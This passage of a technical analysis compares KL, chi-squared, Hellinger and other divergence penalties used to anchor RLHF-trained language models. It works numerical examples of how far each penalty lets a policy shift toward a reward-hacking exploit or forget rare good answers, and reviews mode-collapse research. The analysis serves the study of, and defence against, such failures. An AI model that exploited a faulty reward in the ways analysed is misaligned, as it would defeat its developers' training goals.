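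*Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures* (2020) reports a finding by Kuchibhotla and colleagues that the γ-divergence can fail when fitting an exponential distribution, which has its highest density at zero. If the data include one very small value, such as 0.0001, the estimated scale can end up close to zero. A model with such a small scale gives that point a very high density, and the logarithm removes the penalty that would otherwise offset it. The normalization that makes the γ-divergence immune to many distant outliers therefore also exposes it to this failure. With γ = 1 and a true scale of 1, a rough calculation suggests that one point at 0.0001 can outweigh about 80 ordinary observations. The density power divergence with α = 1 does not fail in this way once there are more than four observations, because its first term rises too quickly as the scale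 shrinks.

### Choosing the tuning parameter

None of these theorems gives a value for α or γ. The right amount of robustness depends on how much of the data is bad and how bad it is, which the statistician usually doesn't know. Basak, Basu and Jones (2021), in *On the 'optimal' density power divergence tuning parameter*, call the choice "a major challenge". An established approach estimates the total error at each α and picks the α with the smallest error, but it measures the error from a preliminary robust estimate, and the α it picks depends on that estimate. Basak and colleagues refined the procedure to remove this dependence.

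The refinement did not settle how to choose the tuning parameter. *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence* (2021) proposes a different criterion, the H-score, and compares it with a rival method on the same data. The two methods selected values of 0.09 and 0.23. For a normal mean, density power estimators with those values have efficiencies of about 0.99 and 0.95. The fitted curves were almost identical, so the choice made little difference here. *Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024), which uses the γ-divergence, describes finding the best γ for a given situation as an open problem.

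*Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation for the Gamma Distribution* (2026), a study of rainfall, leaves out one observation at a time, fits the model to the rest, and chooses the α whose fitted distributions best predict the ranks of the omitted observations. This rule is sensible for describing rainfall, because most of the observations are sound and the aim is to fit them well. But it assumes that the statistician wants agreement with the data, and it does not help decide how far a model should depart from them.

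## Mathematical analysis of the divergence as a price on drift

Lindsay's theory describes a model that a statistician fits to data. To apply it to an anchor, let the reference take the place of the data and the policy take the place of the fitted model. The Pearson residual of a response y is then

δ(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 = 1/u(y) − 1.

An outlier, with a large δ, is now a response that the reference gave often and the policy has almost stopped giving, which is forgetting. An inlier, with δ near −1, is a response that the policy gives far more often than the reference did, as in reward hacking. A response that becomes a hundred times rarer has a δ of 99, while one that becomes a hundred times more common has a δ of −0.99.

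*Estimation and tests for models satisfying linear constraints with unknown parameter* (2008) compares divergences by how fast their generators grow as the argument u approaches zero and as it becomes large. Fast growth near zero makes an estimator sensitive to outliers, and fast growth at large u makes it sensitive to inliers. In an anchor, the same growth near zero protects against forgetting, and at large u it protects against reward hacking. An anchor that reacts weakly to outliers, as a robust estimator does, therefore lets the policy forget.

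### The optimality condition

Suppose the policy can give any probability to any response to a prompt. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

with the probabilities summing to one. Raising π(y) slightly increases the average reward at the rate r(y) and the penalty at the rate β f′(u(y)), because the π_ref in front of f cancels the one inside it. At the optimum, moving probability from one response to another brings no gain, so every response that keeps some probability satisfies

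r(y) − β f′(u(y)) = constant.

The term β f′(u) is the marginal price of drift. Only differences in price between responses matter, because one response can gain probability only if another loses it.

*f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2018) derives this condition for reinforcement learning in general, and Wu and colleagues use it for RLHF. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) also covers two special cases. If f′ stays finite as u falls to zero, the best policy may give some responses no probability. If f′ has an upper limit as u grows, the constant must exceed the highest reward minus β times that limit.

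The link to Lindsay comes from rewriting f. A disparity has the form Σ m G(δ), and with π as the model m this makes f(u) = u·G(1/u − 1). Differentiating gives

f′(u) = G(δ) − (1 + δ)G′(δ) = −A(δ).

The marginal price of drift is therefore −β times Lindsay's residual adjustment function, up to a constant that has no effect. *Estimation and tests* already writes the function as the generator's derivative at 1/(1 + δ), so only its interpretation as a price on drift is new here.

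The link also holds for a policy that cannot represent every distribution. To fit a model m to data, a statistician solves Σ A(δ)∇m = 0. Adding a reward changes the equation to Σ [r(y) + βA(δ(y))] ∇π(y) = 0, so the policy balances the reward against the same term that draws a fitted model toward its data.

The next table scales every generator so that f″(1) = 1, which gives all the prices the same slope at u = 1. A negative price means that restoring probability to the response would lower the penalty.

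| Anchor | Name when the reference is the data | f′(u) | At u = 100 | At u = 1/100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² from the reference | Neyman χ² | u − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | None |
| Reverse KL | KL with arguments swapped | log u | 4.6 | −4.6 | None |
| Hellinger | Hellinger | 2 − 2/√u | 1.8 | −18 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Jensen–Shannon | 2 log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1.4 | −7.8 | 1.4 |
| Forward KL | Maximum likelihood | 1 − 1/u | 0.99 | −99 | 1 |

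The first anchor, the χ²-divergence from the reference, goes by two conflicting names. It divides by π_ref, which here stands for the data, so in Lindsay's terms it is Neyman's χ². Belousov and Peters, like Latham and Moharrami, call the same formula Pearson's. Of the five anchors, it reacts least to dropped responses, but a reader who looked up "Pearson" in the statistical results would expect it to react most.

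### Two worked examples

In both examples β = 1 and the generators are the scaled ones.

In the first, the reference gives ordinary responses a total probability of 0.999 and an exploit 0.001. Ordinary responses earn a reward of 0, and the exploit earns 5 because the reward is faulty. In the second, the reference splits its probability equally between two kinds of good response, or modes, which earn 0 and 5. The optimality condition gives these results:

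| Anchor | Probability of the exploit | Probability left to the weaker mode |
|---|---|---|
| χ² from the reference | 0.6% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 12.9% | 0.7% |
| Forward KL | 80.0% | 9.0% |
| Hellinger | 84.4% | 4.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 91.1% | 2.9% |

In each case, the prices of the two responses must differ by 5, as their rewards do. For χ², the price is u − 1, so the exploit becomes about six times as common as before. For reverse KL, the price is log u, so the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, from 1:999 to 148:999.

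Under forward KL, the exploit's price cannot exceed 1. The other 4 must come from the ordinary responses, and their price reaches −4 only after they lose four fifths of their probability. Rarity under the reference therefore gives almost no protection. If the exploit were a million times rarer, it would still end with 80% of the probability under forward KL and 84% under Hellinger, compared with 0.000015% under reverse KL.

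A rare exploit stays rare if its extra reward is below a threshold of β times the ceiling. Above that threshold, it makes up a large share of the model's outputs, however rare it was in the reference model. With β = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.1 for forward KL and 0.2 for Hellinger.

The second example mostly reverses the order, because an anchor that penalizes added probability heavily tends to penalize lost probability lightly. The χ² price never falls below −1. When the favoured mode has all the probability, its u is 2 and its price is 1, so the two modes' prices can differ by at most 2. A reward difference of 5 exceeds that, so the weaker mode disappears. In the general condition given by Belousov and Peters, every response keeps some probability under χ² if β is greater than the reference's average reward minus the worst response's reward, which is 2.5 here. The forward KL price has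 no lower limit, so forward KL keeps the most of the weaker mode. The difference between the χ² and forward KL results is the usual contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering penalties.

The reversal is incomplete, since forward KL does better than Hellinger in both examples. When the exploit's reward is 5, both anchors have nearly reached their ceilings, and the exploit's share depends on how strongly they penalize the loss of ordinary responses. When the reward is 2, the shares are in the order the ceilings suggest: 0.3% under χ², 0.7% under reverse KL, 15% under Hellinger and 50% under forward KL.

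Simulations in *Estimation and tests* showed a similar reversal. One set of samples had 15% of its observations at a single wrong value, and another lacked all observations in one interval. Of the divergences tested, the χ² that divides by the data was the most robust in the first case and the least robust in the second, and the reverse was true of the χ² that divides by the model.

### A robust estimator can make a bad anchor

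Statisticians have also designed disparities that are robust to both outliers and inliers. *Consistency, efficiency and robustness of conditional disparity methods* (2013) points to one, G(δ) = e^(−δ). It is the worst anchor against both kinds of harm because its price is bounded. The price is (1 + 1/u)e^(1 − 1/u) − 2, which always lies between −2 and 0.72, so no two responses can differ in price by more than 2.72. A reward difference of 5 exceeds that limit, so the exploit takes all the probability in the first example, and the weaker mode loses all of it in the second.

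An anchor can also heavily penalize both large increases and large decreases in probability relative to the reference. As Shannon (2020) notes in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, an f-divergence is linear in its generator, so the average of two f-divergences is also an f-divergence. Averaging the χ² that divides by the reference with the χ² that divides by the policy holds the exploit at about 1% and leaves 12% on the weaker mode. That nearly matches χ² on the first test and beats forward KL on the second. The trade-off between the two harms therefore comes from using a single power of u and does not apply to all anchors.

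### The reference contains no bad data

A reference model gives the exact probability of any response, so there is no need to estimate a density or choose a kernel width. No fraction ε of the reference is contaminated in the statistical sense, so the breakdown point does not apply. The small-sample inlier problem also disappears, because even a reference probability of one in a billion has no sampling error.

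The reference model may still have undesirable behaviours that training is meant to remove. An anchor that preserves rare and common responses alike will preserve these too. Theorems about contaminated samples do not establish which behaviours to keep. In the anchored objective, errors enter mainly through the reward.

Redescending behaviour does carry over, but it needs a new interpretation. In a simplified model with one logit (the raw score a language model turns into a probability) per response, the anchor's pull on a dropped response is roughly β·A(δ)·π(y), so it depends on the policy's current probability as well as the price. Suppose the reference gave a response 10% of the time and the policy now gives it once in a million. With β = 1, the pull is about 0.1 under forward KL, 0.0006 under Hellinger, 0.00001 under reverse KL and 0.000001 under χ².

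This fading pull makes a distant outlier harmless to an estimator, but with an anchor it means that a forgotten response may hardly recover during training, even if the optimal policy would give it more probability.

### Small drift and equal β

The choice of divergence matters only when density ratios are far from 1. Shannon shows that smooth f-divergences between nearby distributions agree to second order, up to a scale factor. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that the ratio of an f-divergence to χ² approaches ½f″(1) as the distributions converge. Total variation is an exception because its generator has a corner at u = 1.

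In the two-mode example, reducing the reward difference from 5 to 0.1 leaves the weaker mode with 47.5% of the probability under all five anchors. In the exploit example, the same change leaves the exploit at 0.11% under all of them. As drift grows, the anchors' prices first differ in the t² term, which depends on Lindsay's curvature A″(0). If u = 1 + t, the price is approximately t − (1 + ½A″(0))t². For a response that has become 10% more common (t = 0.1), the price is 0.100 under χ² and 0.091 under forward KL.

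Comparing anchors at the same β can therefore mislead in two ways. First, without rescaling, f″(1) is 2 for χ², 1 for either KL, and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger in their usual forms, so the same β makes χ² eight times as strict as Jensen–Shannon near the reference. Second, rescaling corrects this only for small drift, and at u = 100 the rescaled prices still range from 0.99 to 99. *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (Cruz, Calmon and Yu, 2026) argues more broadly that the value of an f-divergence has no universal meaning as a degree of closeness, and is most informative in comparisons within one divergence.

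### Tokens and whole responses

The density ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.1 times as likely as it was under the reference, the response becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. An anchor can use either ratio, and the choice changes the price:

| Anchor | Sum of the 100 token prices | Price of the whole response |
|---|---|---|
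| χ² from the reference | 10.0 | 13,780 |
| Reverse KL | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Hellinger | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Forward KL | 9.1 | 1.0 |

When drift is spread over a long answer, the five anchors differ by about a tenth if applied to each token, but by four orders of magnitude if applied to the whole response. When a single token accounts for all the drift, the token-level and whole-response penalties match. A token-level χ² anchor will therefore penalize a sudden switch, such as a change of language, much more than a token-level KL anchor will, but the two will penalize a gradual change about equally. A result for a token-level penalty is weak evidence about the same divergence applied to whole responses.

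The KL divergence is special because its sequence-level value is the expected sum of its token-level values, even though each token depends on the ones before it. This chain rule requires the prefix, the text before each token, to be sampled from the right model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derive the rule for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. For an anchor, the prefixes must come from the policy for reverse KL and from the reference for forward KL. Computing forward KL token by token along the policy's own responses therefore gives a different penalty from the sequence-level forward KL.

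Other divergences combine across independent parts by different rules, or by none. Cruz and colleagues prove that the divergence of a pair of independent parts depends only on the divergences of the parts for just two groups. Non-negative combinations of the two KL divergences add up. Power divergences, which include χ² and squared Hellinger, combine as D₁ + D₂ + γD₁D₂, where γ is a constant. If each of 100 independent tokens has a divergence of 0.01, the total is 1.0 under KL, 1.7 under χ² and 0.63 under squared Hellinger, which cannot exceed 1. Real tokens are not independent, so the rule for power divergences fails for them.

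*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves that the sum of token-level total variation distances is only an upper bound on the sequence-level distance. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) splits the sequence-level Jensen–Shannon divergence exactly into per-step terms, using prefixes from both models. But each term compares a model with the midpoint of the two whole-sequence distributions, so the terms are not ordinary token-level Jensen–Shannon divergences.

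Even with KL, an implementation can follow the wrong gradient. An early token affects which prefixes come later, and therefore how much later tokens drift. The gradient of the sequence-level divergence includes this effect, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) separates from the sum of the token-level gradients. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the sequence-level version weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. The token-level version uses only the token's own log-ratio, so it does not discourage an early token that looks harmless but leads to text the reference would rarely generate.

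### What efficiency could mean

Statistical efficiency has no direct counterpart here, because an anchor does not estimate an unknown parameter. Lindsay's finer measure, second-order efficiency, is best when A″(0) = 0, which is true only of forward KL among the five anchors. But this is no reason to prefer forward KL as an anchor, because second-order efficiency also measures precision in estimating a parameter.

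One substitute is the reward gained per unit of drift, but the comparison depends on which divergence measures the drift. A policy that maximizes reward minus β·D earns the most reward possible for its amount of D, so no other anchor earns more reward at the same D. Plotting reward against reverse KL therefore favours a reverse-KL anchor, at least if training reaches the optimum.

To compare the anchors more fairly, we can fix the level of protection and measure how much legitimate reward remains. For each anchor, we choose the β that keeps the exploit in the first example at 1%, then use the same β for the two modes, where the average reward starts at 2.5 and can reach 5.

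| Anchor | β needed | Weaker mode keeps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² from the reference | 0.56 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Reverse KL | 2.16 | 9% | 4.55 |
| Hellinger | 3.63 | 22% | 3.88 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.15 | 25% | 3.77 |
| Forward KL | 5.50 | 31% | 3.47 |

If the reward is accurate for the two modes, χ² is the most efficient anchor, since it blocks the exploit without reducing the legitimate gain. But if the weaker mode is worth keeping for reasons the reward doesn't capture, the same row shows complete forgetting. The exploit's rarity also affects the comparison. For an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion, reverse KL needs a β of only 0.31, while forward KL still needs 4.95.

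Efficiency can also mean learning from less feedback. Wu and colleagues analyse online RLHF, in which the policy collects new preference labels as it learns. They bound the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, and the bound grows with log T for every divergence they cover. It includes a constant equal to the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)). Apart from a factor of 1/β and the effect of normalization, this expression is the relative change in a response's probability per small change in its estimated reward. It equals 1 for reverse KL at every u. At u = 1,000 it is 32 for Hellinger, about 500 for Jensen–Shannon and 1,000 for forward KL, so small errors in the reward can move the policy much further under these divergences than under reverse KL.

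For χ², the expression is 0.001 at u = 1,000 but grows without limit as u approaches zero. The theorem excludes plain χ² because its optimal policy can assign some responses zero probability. The expression plays a role similar to the influence function's, but for errors in the reward rather than in the data. The bounds measure each policy's shortfall on its own penalized objective, so they cannot be used to rank the anchors against each other.

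Finally, training programs estimate the anchor's gradient from samples, and a noisier estimate needs more samples. Each sample of the response that is 13,800 times as likely as before contributes 9.5 to an estimate of reverse KL and about 13,800 to an estimate of sequence-level χ². A few such responses can dominate a batch's χ² estimate. The logarithm in reverse KL reduces this noise, which is a practical advantage unrelated to where the optimal policy lies.

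A good estimator of the divergence can still give a poor estimate of its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimators of reverse KL. K1 is the log-ratio log u. K3 is 1/u − 1 + log u, which has the same mean and usually a lower variance. A training program can subtract either estimator from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL when the policy generates its own training samples. K1 in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, so on average it does not anchor the policy.

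Shah and colleagues checked this on a small model of binary sequences for which they could calculate the true gradient. In 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, K1 in the reward had little bias. K3 had high bias and high variance in both positions, despite its reputation for low variance.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, popularized using K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues give the expected gradient of this version as the average of −(1/u)∇log π over the policy's tokens. Since 1/u is π_ref/π, averaging over the policy's choice of the next token gives −Σ π_ref ∇log π, the gradient of the token-level forward KL. A program that reports a reverse-KL penalty can therefore be training with forward-KL prices, which are bounded when a token gains probability but unbounded when it loses probability. The forward-KL and reverse-KL prices are almost the same near the reference, but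 for a token whose probability has risen a hundredfold, the forward-KL price is 0.99 and the reverse-KL price is 4.6.

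## Mathematical analysis of mode-seeking and mass-covering penalties

Machine-learning textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, and researchers often choose an anchor by these labels. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, blames reverse KL when reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of answers, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose other f-divergences to fix this. The labels come from variational inference, where a simple distribution approximates one that is too complicated to compute with. There the divergence is used to fit one distribution to the other, so the labels may not apply when it is used as an anchor.

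### The textbook rule

Suppose the target p is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and 4, and the approximation q must be a single normal distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) illustrates the rule with a mixture of this kind. The q that minimizes forward KL, KL(p‖q), has the same mean and variance as p, by a standard theorem that *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) restates. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 4² = 17. Minimizing reverse KL, KL(q‖p), gives two equally good solutions, each of which covers one peak almost exactly.

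| Approximation q | Forward KL(p‖q) | Reverse KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| One peak: mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 15.3 | 0.69 |
| Both peaks: mean 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 0.72 | 2.10 |

Forward KL penalizes the narrow fit heavily because half of the target's samples come from the peak at −4, where that fit has almost no density. The missed peak hardly affects reverse KL because the narrow fit produces almost no samples there. The narrow fit's reverse KL is only log 2, because its density is twice the target's around the peak it covers. The broad fit has 37% of its samples between −2 and 2, compared with only 2% of the target's.

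The α-divergences form a continuous scale that includes both KLs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write the generator as

f(u) = (u^α − αu − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)),

where u is the model's probability divided by the target's. The limit α → 0 gives forward KL and α → 1 gives reverse KL. Halfway between them, α = ½ gives the squared Hellinger distance, up to a constant factor, and α = 2 gives the χ²-divergence that divides by the target. These are the power divergences of Cressie and Read again, with α = −λ. Authors disagree about which way the scale runs: *Rethinking Collapsed Variational Bayes Inference for LDA* (2012) puts forward KL at 1 and reverse KL at 0.

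In the middle of the scale, the result also depends on the target. The broad fit has the smaller Hellinger distance when the target's peaks are at −4 and 4, but the fit to a single peak does when they are at −6 and 6.

The rule that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers mass holds only when the approximation is too simple for the target and training minimizes the divergence to that target. In a simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), this contrast appeared when the approximation was a single normal distribution. When it was a flexible distribution that could take any shape, both KLs recovered both of the target's peaks.

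### The target that a penalty defines

In RLHF, the reference is not the target. The reward, the reference, β and the choice of divergence together define the target. With a reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), where R is the reward. For any two responses, this gives

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the reference's proportions stay the same. For example, if the reference gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1, the first remains 15 times as common as the second at the optimum, whatever β is. Unequal rewards can change the proportions too much. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

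When the better response is rarer, β determines which response dominates. In one of their simulations, two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy switched from the more common response to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A forward-KL penalty defines a different target,

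π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the number, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* studies the same problem and splits the objective into a reward term and an imitation term that trains the policy on the reference's own responses. Equal rewards leave the reference's proportions unchanged here too, so changing the direction of the KL does nothing for the rarer correct answer.

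Korbak and colleagues showed that maximizing reward with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to the target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds that this holds only when the penalty is applied. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to a target, unless the reward is constant. For the gradients to match, the target would have to include the policy's own probabilities multiplied by a term that varies with the reward, so the target would change as the policy changed.

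Training with a forward-KL penalty does minimize a divergence to its own target, just not a KL. If G is the optimal policy and v = π/G, subtracting the objective at π from its value at G leaves

β Σ π_ref(y) · (v(y) − 1 − log v(y)),

which is an Itakura–Saito divergence weighted by the reference. It becomes infinite if the policy entirely drops a response that the reference gives, so it keeps one property of forward KL.

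### Weak penalties

Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The second is nearly as good as the first, but its share at the optimum depends heavily on β:

| β | Share under reverse KL | Share under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.0045% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, both anchors specify a collapsed target at β = 0.001, which a perfect training algorithm would reach. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that coverage depends "primarily on other factors" than the direction of the KL. The abstract of the published version, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describes the regularizer's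 role as "more nuanced". The table supports this more cautious wording, since the shares at β = 0.001 are both small but differ by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Forward KL also does not penalize responses that the reference never gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if such a response has a higher reward than anything the reference gives, the optimal policy can assign it nonzero probability. The exploit in the previous section would still make up 80% of outputs under forward KL if its reference probability were exactly zero.

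### Raising the reward of rare answers

Since the formula for the ratio shows when two responses will be equally likely, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards to make it happen. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts by setting a threshold for a good response. In each batch, it finds the good response z with the highest reference probability, and it gives every other good response y the reward

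R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example with correct answers at 30% and 2%, the rarer answer's reward increases by β log 15, which is only 0.027 at β = 0.01. Under reverse KL, this increase exactly offsets the rarer answer's lower probability under the reference, so the two answers become equally likely.

In the paper's simulations, MARA equalized the probabilities of the good responses under both KLs, but the algebra guarantees this only for reverse KL. With a forward-KL penalty, adding 0.027 to the rarer answer's reward would overshoot and give it about 88% of the outputs, because forward KL puts a low upper limit on the marginal penalty for added probability. A second version of MARA also replaces the reference probability of y with that of z, which equalizes the two answers' probabilities under forward KL.

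In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to output 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often.

Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred. But with equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original mix, so a run that settles on 2 has moved away from its optimum, which the shape of the target cannot explain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the policy changes during training. It proves that when training maximizes expected reward alone, the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where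 p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one therefore gains faster, and chance can decide which one gets ahead. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency. A KL penalty opposes the drift and gives the objective a single optimum, but a weak penalty may not bring the policy back before training ends.

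In the second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations, using a reward model. They added MARA to an algorithm similar to RLOO, which is related to GRPO. They then tested the model on creative questions, with ten answers per prompt, and scored the answers with a second reward model.

| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers per prompt | Semantic diversity |
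|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. The forward-KL version's gains over RLOO are about twice what chance would produce given those errors, while the reverse-KL version's gains are small enough to be due to chance. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, fell in every trained model.

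The chemistry experiments used REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for designing drug-like molecules. The reward combined predicted binding, similarity to known drugs and ease of synthesis, and each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On two tasks, MARA raised the average number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 5,433 to 5,635. Above 0.85, the averages rose from 1,614 to 1,796 and from 1,098 to 1,235, though the results varied widely between the five runs. In these runs, REINVENT's σ, the weight on the reward, was 128. At σ = 256, plain REINVENT found more of these molecules than MARA in three of the four comparisons, so the chemistry evidence for MARA is weak.

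MARA assumes that the reward correctly identifies good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it in effect relaxes the KL penalty for high-reward responses. This includes any exploit that scores above the threshold, and the exploit's bonus is larger the less probable it is under the reference. If a sound answer has a reference probability of 30% and an equally rewarded exploit has 0.01%, an ordinary reverse-KL penalty keeps the sound answer 3,000 times as common, whereas MARA makes the two equally common.

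### What a forward-KL penalty still guarantees

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, argues for forward KL because it becomes infinite when a policy drops a response entirely, and concludes that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to one mode "without penalty". That is too strong, since dropping one of two equal modes raises reverse KL by log 2. This penalty is finite, however, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

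Reverse KL also keeps probabilities above zero, but this is a weak guarantee by itself. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives every action some probability if the reference does, and infers that the policy cannot collapse, even though a probability as small as 10⁻⁴¹% would meet that condition.

The two penalties place different lower bounds on a response's probability. If a response's reward is g below the highest available, the forward-KL optimum keeps at least β/(β + g) of its reference probability, because Λ can exceed the highest reward by at most β. The reverse-KL optimum keeps at least e^(−g/β) of it. With g = 1 and β = 0.1, these bounds are 1/11 and about 1/22,000. With the same g and β = 0.001, the forward-KL bound is still about 1/1,000.

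Whether that is enough depends on the use. Someone who reads one answer will almost never see a response that appears 0.5% of the time, but someone who samples 1,000 candidate proofs and checks them all by computer has a 99% chance of finding it. Forward KL therefore has an advantage against forgetting, even where GX-Chen and colleagues would call both targets collapsed.

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence below δ in either direction keeps every probability within √(δ/2) of its target value, although *TMPO* also cites the inequality as a guarantee that reverse KL cannot offer. The bound is absolute, so it gives rare modes little protection. At δ = 0.005, it allows an error of 5 percentage points, enough to lose a 5% mode entirely. Only forward KL's infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to a target mode rules out that loss.

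All these results about optima assume that the policy can reach them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) argues that real language models cannot, and that this is why they collapse when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. One example has five possible outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the filtered model, which keeps only the correct outputs in their original proportions, giving them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The real model in this example can reach only two policies. The broad one follows the filtered model but gives wrong outputs 7% of the time. The narrow one is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output.

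With a reverse-KL penalty, the narrow policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. A forward-KL penalty lowers that threshold only to about 0.048. If training instead minimizes forward KL from the filtered model to the policy, the broad policy does much better, with a divergence of 0.07 against 0.91 for the narrow one. The textbook rule works here because forward KL now measures fit to a target that the model is too limited to match. Kruszewski and colleagues train this way, using α-divergences to the filtered model.

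It is still unclear how limited large language models are in this sense. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the family of distributions a network can represent does not in general contain the true distribution of language, but this does not show how far a trained policy falls short of a particular target. Training comparisons do not settle the question either. Reverse KL outperformed forward KL on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), but forward KL did better in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025). The latter measured drift from a modified copy of the current policy rather than from a fixed reference.

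The two groups also disagree about what makes a policy good. Kruszewski and colleagues, like Dymetman, treat the filtered model as the ideal because it preserves all the variety of the reference's correct answers. By GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, the same distribution can count as collapsed, because an answer that was rare in the reference stays rare. An anchor can at best preserve the reference's variety, so making rare correct answers common requires changing the reward or the target.

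## Guarantees and tests when the reward is wrong

To prevent reward hacking, an anchor has to work on responses that the reference rarely gave, where the reward model is least reliable. Suppose the reference gives a certain response one time in a million, and the policy gives it 1% of the time, taking that probability proportionally from everything else. The penalties are

- reverse KL: 0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log 0.99 = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms);
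- χ²: 0.01²/0.000001 = 100.

If the response were a million times rarer still, reverse KL would rise only to 0.22, while χ² would rise to 100 million. Under reverse KL, occasional use of a very rare response adds only a small penalty. The harm this can do depends on how large the mistaken rewards for rare responses can be.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward used in training as the true value of a response plus an error. Their results depend on the tail of this error for responses sampled from the reference, which is how quickly the probability of an error above t falls as t grows. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light otherwise.

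To raise the average reward by about c, the policy in their main proof gives responses with rewards above t a total probability of c/t. The table below shows this for c = 10 with a light tail, e^(−t), and a heavy tail, t^(−3). The average reward rises by at least 10 in every row.

| Favoured rewards | Share of the policy's responses | Reverse KL, light tail | Reverse KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail |
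|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

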